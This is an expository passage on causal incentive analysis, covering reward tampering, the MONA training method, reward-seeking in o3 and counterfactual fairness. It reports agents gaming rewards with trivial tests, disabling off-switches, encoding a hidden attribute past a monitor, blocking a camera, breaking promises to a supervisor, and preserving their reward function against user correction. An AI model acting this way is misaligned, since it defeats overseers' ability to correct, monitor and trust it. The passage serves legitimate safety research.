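The tests so far apply to a single decision, but most agents act repeatedly. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The first treats the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, but this hides which action an incentive belongs to. The second fixes the rules for all but one decision and analyzes the remaining one.

Carey takes the latter approach, and illustrates it with a lock that opens only if both of its dials are at 9. An agent that has set the first dial to 9 has an instrumental control incentive on the position of the second. An agent that has set the first dial to 8 has none, because the lock will stay shut anyway. An incentive at one decision can therefore depend on the rules for the others, and Carey distinguishes four cases, from strongest to weakest. The incentive may be present:

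- under every policy;
- under every optimal policy;
- under at least one optimal policy;
- under at least one policy.

Carey's Proposition 1 shows that each kind of incentive implies the ones below it. The lock has an incentive of the second kind but not the first. Proposition 2 lets us treat every decision but one as an ordinary variable and apply the test for a single decision. If the test excludes the incentive, none of the four kinds can occur at the remaining decision. This works because the weakest kind allows any rules for the other decisions, just as a diagram allows any functions for its ordinary variables.

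Carey states Proposition 2 for instrumental control, impact and response incentives (a response incentive is present when every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in a variable). The proposition does not cover value of control. The nearest result is in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022), which gives a sound and complete test for value of information with several decisions. The diagram must be soluble, meaning that the agent can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules it followed earlier. This always holds if the agent forgets nothing. The test deletes nonrequisite information links one at a time until none remain, because deleting one can make another nonrequisite.

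Van Merwijk and colleagues leave value of control to future work, but known results already give half of a graphical test for it. In a soluble diagram, removing nonrequisite information links never lowers the best attainable utility, so the soundness argument for a single decision still applies. If a variable has no directed path to a utility node once those links are removed, controlling it has no value.

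Completeness is harder to prove, because one decision can make up for what another lacks. In an example from van Merwijk and colleagues, the agent earns 1 if its later decision matches X, which it observes before both decisions. The earlier decision could copy X and pass it on, but the later one can copy X directly. A model built around a single path, like those in the proofs for one decision, therefore gives no value to observing X before the earlier decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues had to combine many such paths into a tree to prove completeness for value of information, and a proof for value of control would have to handle the same difficulty.

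## What the tests show about reward tampering and fairness

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that bring a high total reward. A program called the reward function calculates each reward from information about the state of the world, and users may correct it along the way. An agent that can affect the program, its inputs or the corrections may be able to raise its reward without doing its task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The term does not cover an agent that finds an easy way to score well under a badly written reward function without changing it.

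An agent can tamper with its reward function or with the information the function receives. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. In a hypothetical example of the second kind, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

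### The path through the reward function

Everitt and colleagues model the first kind of tampering by making the reward function a variable that the agent's action can change. For a single step, the main arrows are:

- action → next state
- action → next reward function
- next state → next reward
- next reward function → next reward

The designers want the agent to earn its reward through the state. But the diagram also has a directed path from the action through the reward function to the reward, so by Theorem 18 it admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function. The incentive is absent if the function already gives the maximum reward in every state, because the agent then gains nothing by changing it.

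In a small grid world, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting a square that represents the user corrects the function, and the agent can also change it by stepping on two other squares. An optimal standard agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

### A lock compared with a redesign

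A one-decision model with invented numbers shows the difference between preventing an agent from changing its reward function and redesigning its objective. The agent can work or tamper. Working scores 0.6 under the original reward function. Tampering replaces that function with one that always returns 1, but leaves the task undone, which would score 0 under the original function. The last two columns of the table concern the reward function in place after the agent has acted.

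| Design | Best action | Reward | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Tamper | 1 | 0 | Present |
| Agent locked out of the function | Work | 0.6 | 0.4 | Absent |
| Original function scores the outcome | Work | 0.6 | 0 | Absent |

Without protection, the agent tampers and earns a reward of 1. It could not earn more by choosing the reward function directly, so the value of control is zero. To check for an instrumental control incentive, we leave the task undone but restore the reward function that honest work would have left in place. The reward falls from 1 to 0, so the incentive is present.

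A perfect lock removes the arrow from the action to the function, which also removes the incentive. The agent now gets 0.6, but it could get 1 if it controlled the function, so the value of control is 0.4. In the third design, the agent can still alter the function, but the original one scores the outcome. The altered function has no path to the reward, so it has neither value of control nor an instrumental control incentive. The agent would still gain from controlling the original function, but that function was fixed before the agent acted.

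A lock therefore prevents tampering without removing the agent's incentive to tamper. If the lock is imperfect and an attempt to tamper succeeds with probability p, the attempt earns p on average, so it beats honest work once p exceeds 0.6. In the third design, tampering earns 0 however skilled the agent becomes. Everitt and colleagues likewise doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable.

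### Incentives that remain after a redesign

The third design is a one-step version of current-reward-function (current-RF) optimization, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007. At each step, the agent evaluates its plans with the reward function it has at that moment. With several steps, this creates a new path: action → later reward function → later action → later state → score under the current function. If the function changes, the agent's later actions will serve a different goal. An agent that takes this into account may have an incentive to preserve its function, even when its users try to correct it. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

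Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the only incentive such an agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. The function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, carry no information about how the world works, and score states without regard to later versions of itself. The first assumption would fail if, for example, the agent could win people's cooperation by showing them a changed reward function.

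An agent can instead plan as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. This removes the path through the later function, and with it the incentive to preserve the function. In the grid world, the agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the squares that alter the function, so the user corrects the function and the agent gathers diamonds. But such an agent does not protect its function from accidents or prepare for corrections.

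Another approach makes the reward depend on what the users intend, which the agent cannot observe or change. The agent treats their corrections as evidence of that intention. Every path from this evidence to the reward runs through the agent's later actions, so the agent can gain from influencing the evidence only by making it more informative, as with Mr Jones's forecast. That may still be harmful, for instance if the agent forcefully interrogates a user. The designers must also specify how corrections relate to intentions, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

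Tampering with inputs takes a different path, from the action through the sensors and the observation to the reward. In a second grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy is to reward the agent based on its beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. It may also give the agent an incentive to preserve the model that produces them.

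Researchers originally developed these remedies without formal causal analysis, but Everitt, Carey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that the remedies all work by cutting causal links. None of them solves the separate problem of writing a good reward function.

### Evidence from trained systems

The results so far concern optimal policies, but a trained system may not find one, and what it learns also depends on the training algorithm. Everitt and colleagues describe grid-world experiments in which users could interrupt the agent. Agents trained with algorithms that compared whole policies by their total reward learned to disable the off-switch and to hide what they would do, but agents trained with Q-learning did neither. The Q-learning update is calculated as if the agent could always take the best next action, so it leaves out the effect of interruptions.

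Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply Theorem 18 to a training method, MONA, and test it on language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for all the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA uses only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that ordinary training gives each action a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while MONA limits the incentive to the resulting state, the immediate reward and the approval.

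Farquhar and colleagues informally describe a control incentive as the possibility of gaining utility by controlling a variable directly. That is value of control, but their proof uses the test for instrumental control incentives. The difference does not matter for the later rewards, which both tests rule out because they have no path to the utility under MONA. This makes MONA more like the redesign in the table than the lock. But the overseer's approval is part of the utility, so an agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer.

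In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

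In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality, but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more favorably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's performance barely changed.

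These comparisons are informative because both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they optimized. The third experiment is closer to tampering. In a grid world called Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees the box go in. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these rates from the data released with the original study:

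| Training method | Blocks the camera to score twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval in these runs came from a policy already known to be good, which a real overseer would not have. Heath instead used approval from a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so it is weak evidence of how well learned approval would work after full training.

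MONA's protection also depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed each task, and the result determined the approval. The agent again learned to pass on nationality, this time to the frozen copy. In the diagram, this design restores a path from the first action through a later decision to the utility. Farquhar and colleagues also note that MONA cannot prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test answers.

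*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) addresses a separate question, whether trained models pursue reward at all. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents, some of which said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. Other copies learned that the grader rewarded honesty while leadership wanted the task completed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although completing the task meant using it.

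| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports. Across 14 evaluations of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, the tendency to favor the grader's preference also grew on average, but the increase was clear in some and small or uncertain in others.

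The models only acted on beliefs about their grader, so these results are not evidence that they altered it. The results are still relevant to the causal diagrams, which treat reward as the agent's utility. That assumption appears to describe the late version of o3 much better than the early one.

### Response incentives and counterfactual fairness

Changing the nationality on a loan application shows whether a decision responds to nationality. Whether the agent would gain by controlling nationality is a separate question. For questions of fairness, *Agent Incentives* relies on response incentives rather than value of control.

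A policy responds to a variable X if forcing X to some value would change the decision for at least one setting of the noise terms. The policy stays fixed during this intervention, unlike in the definition of value of control. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. By Theorem 12, a diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. This incentive can be desirable, for example when X is a shutdown button.

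It is a concern when X is a sensitive attribute such as race. Under a definition from Kusner and colleagues (2017), a policy is counterfactually fair if a person's decision would have had the same probabilities had their attribute been different. For a person with observations o and attribute a, this requires

Pr(D_{a′} = d | o, a) = Pr(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d and every alternative attribute a′. D_{a′} is the decision that would have followed if the attribute had been a′, including any changes this would have made to the observations. Theorem 14 states that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive.

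*Agent Incentives* applies these results to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. The diagram rests on the assumptions that race affects which school a student attends and that gender has no effect on grades:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade
- gender → predicted grade
- predicted grade → accuracy

The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is the prediction's accuracy. Gender is nonrequisite because it adds no information about the grade once the high school is known. After we delete the information link from gender to the prediction, gender has no path to the prediction or to accuracy, so the diagram admits neither a response incentive nor value of control for gender. Race has a path to the prediction through the high school and another to accuracy through education, so the diagram admits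 both for race.

If the university hides the high school from the predictor, race no longer has a path to the prediction and the response incentive disappears. Race still affects accuracy through education and grades, so the diagram still admits value of control for race.

Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size. Everyone in the first attends school A, where 90% of students later pass, and everyone in the second attends school B, where 40% pass. The predictor guesses whether each student will pass or fail, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

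| What the predictor sees | Best accuracy | Accuracy if it could also set race | Value of control of race | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.15 | Present |
| No high school | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.25 | Absent |

When the school is visible, the predictor guesses "pass" for students at school A and "fail" for students at school B. When the school is hidden, it guesses "pass" for everyone. In both cases, it could reach an accuracy of 0.9 if it could place everyone in school A, where students are easier to predict. Value of control doesn't measure unfairness, since hiding the school makes the predictor counterfactually fair but raises the value of control from 0.15 to 0.25.

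Hiding the school also gives race value of information. In this example, a predictor that learned each applicant's race could raise its accuracy from 0.65 back to 0.75. *Agent Incentives* warns that a predictor may get this information indirectly, through an observation that designers did not expect to correlate with race.

### Unfairness that the predictor introduces

A predictor's outputs can also differ more between groups than the outcomes it was trained to predict. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, call this introduced unfairness and measure it as the gap between two groups' average predictions minus the gap between their average actual outcomes.

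In one example, 80% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants have mathematics degrees, and the rest have statistics degrees. Mathematicians pass a hiring test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. A predictor that must guess pass or fail does best by predicting that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails. Its predicted pass rates for men and women then differ by 0.6, and the predictor introduces 0.588 of that gap. If it minimizes squared error instead, it predicts a pass probability of 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and introduces no unfairness.

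Squared error does not always prevent the problem. In another example, equal numbers of men and women have high musical aptitude, and the final test is fair, but an earlier test fails 10% of high-aptitude women and no high-aptitude men. A predictor that sees only the earlier test introduces a gap of 0.04. Giving it the applicant's gender removes the gap, because it can then correct for the bias in the test. Ashurst and colleagues prove that with squared error and similar measures, an optimal predictor that sees the sensitive attribute never has an incentive to introduce this kind of unfairness. Such an incentive is possible only if knowing the attribute could improve the predictions, which means the attribute must have value of information.

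The correction does not make the predictor counterfactually fair. A high-aptitude woman who failed the earlier test now receives a prediction of 0.14 instead of 0.10. If she had been a man, she would have passed that test and received a prediction of 0.907.
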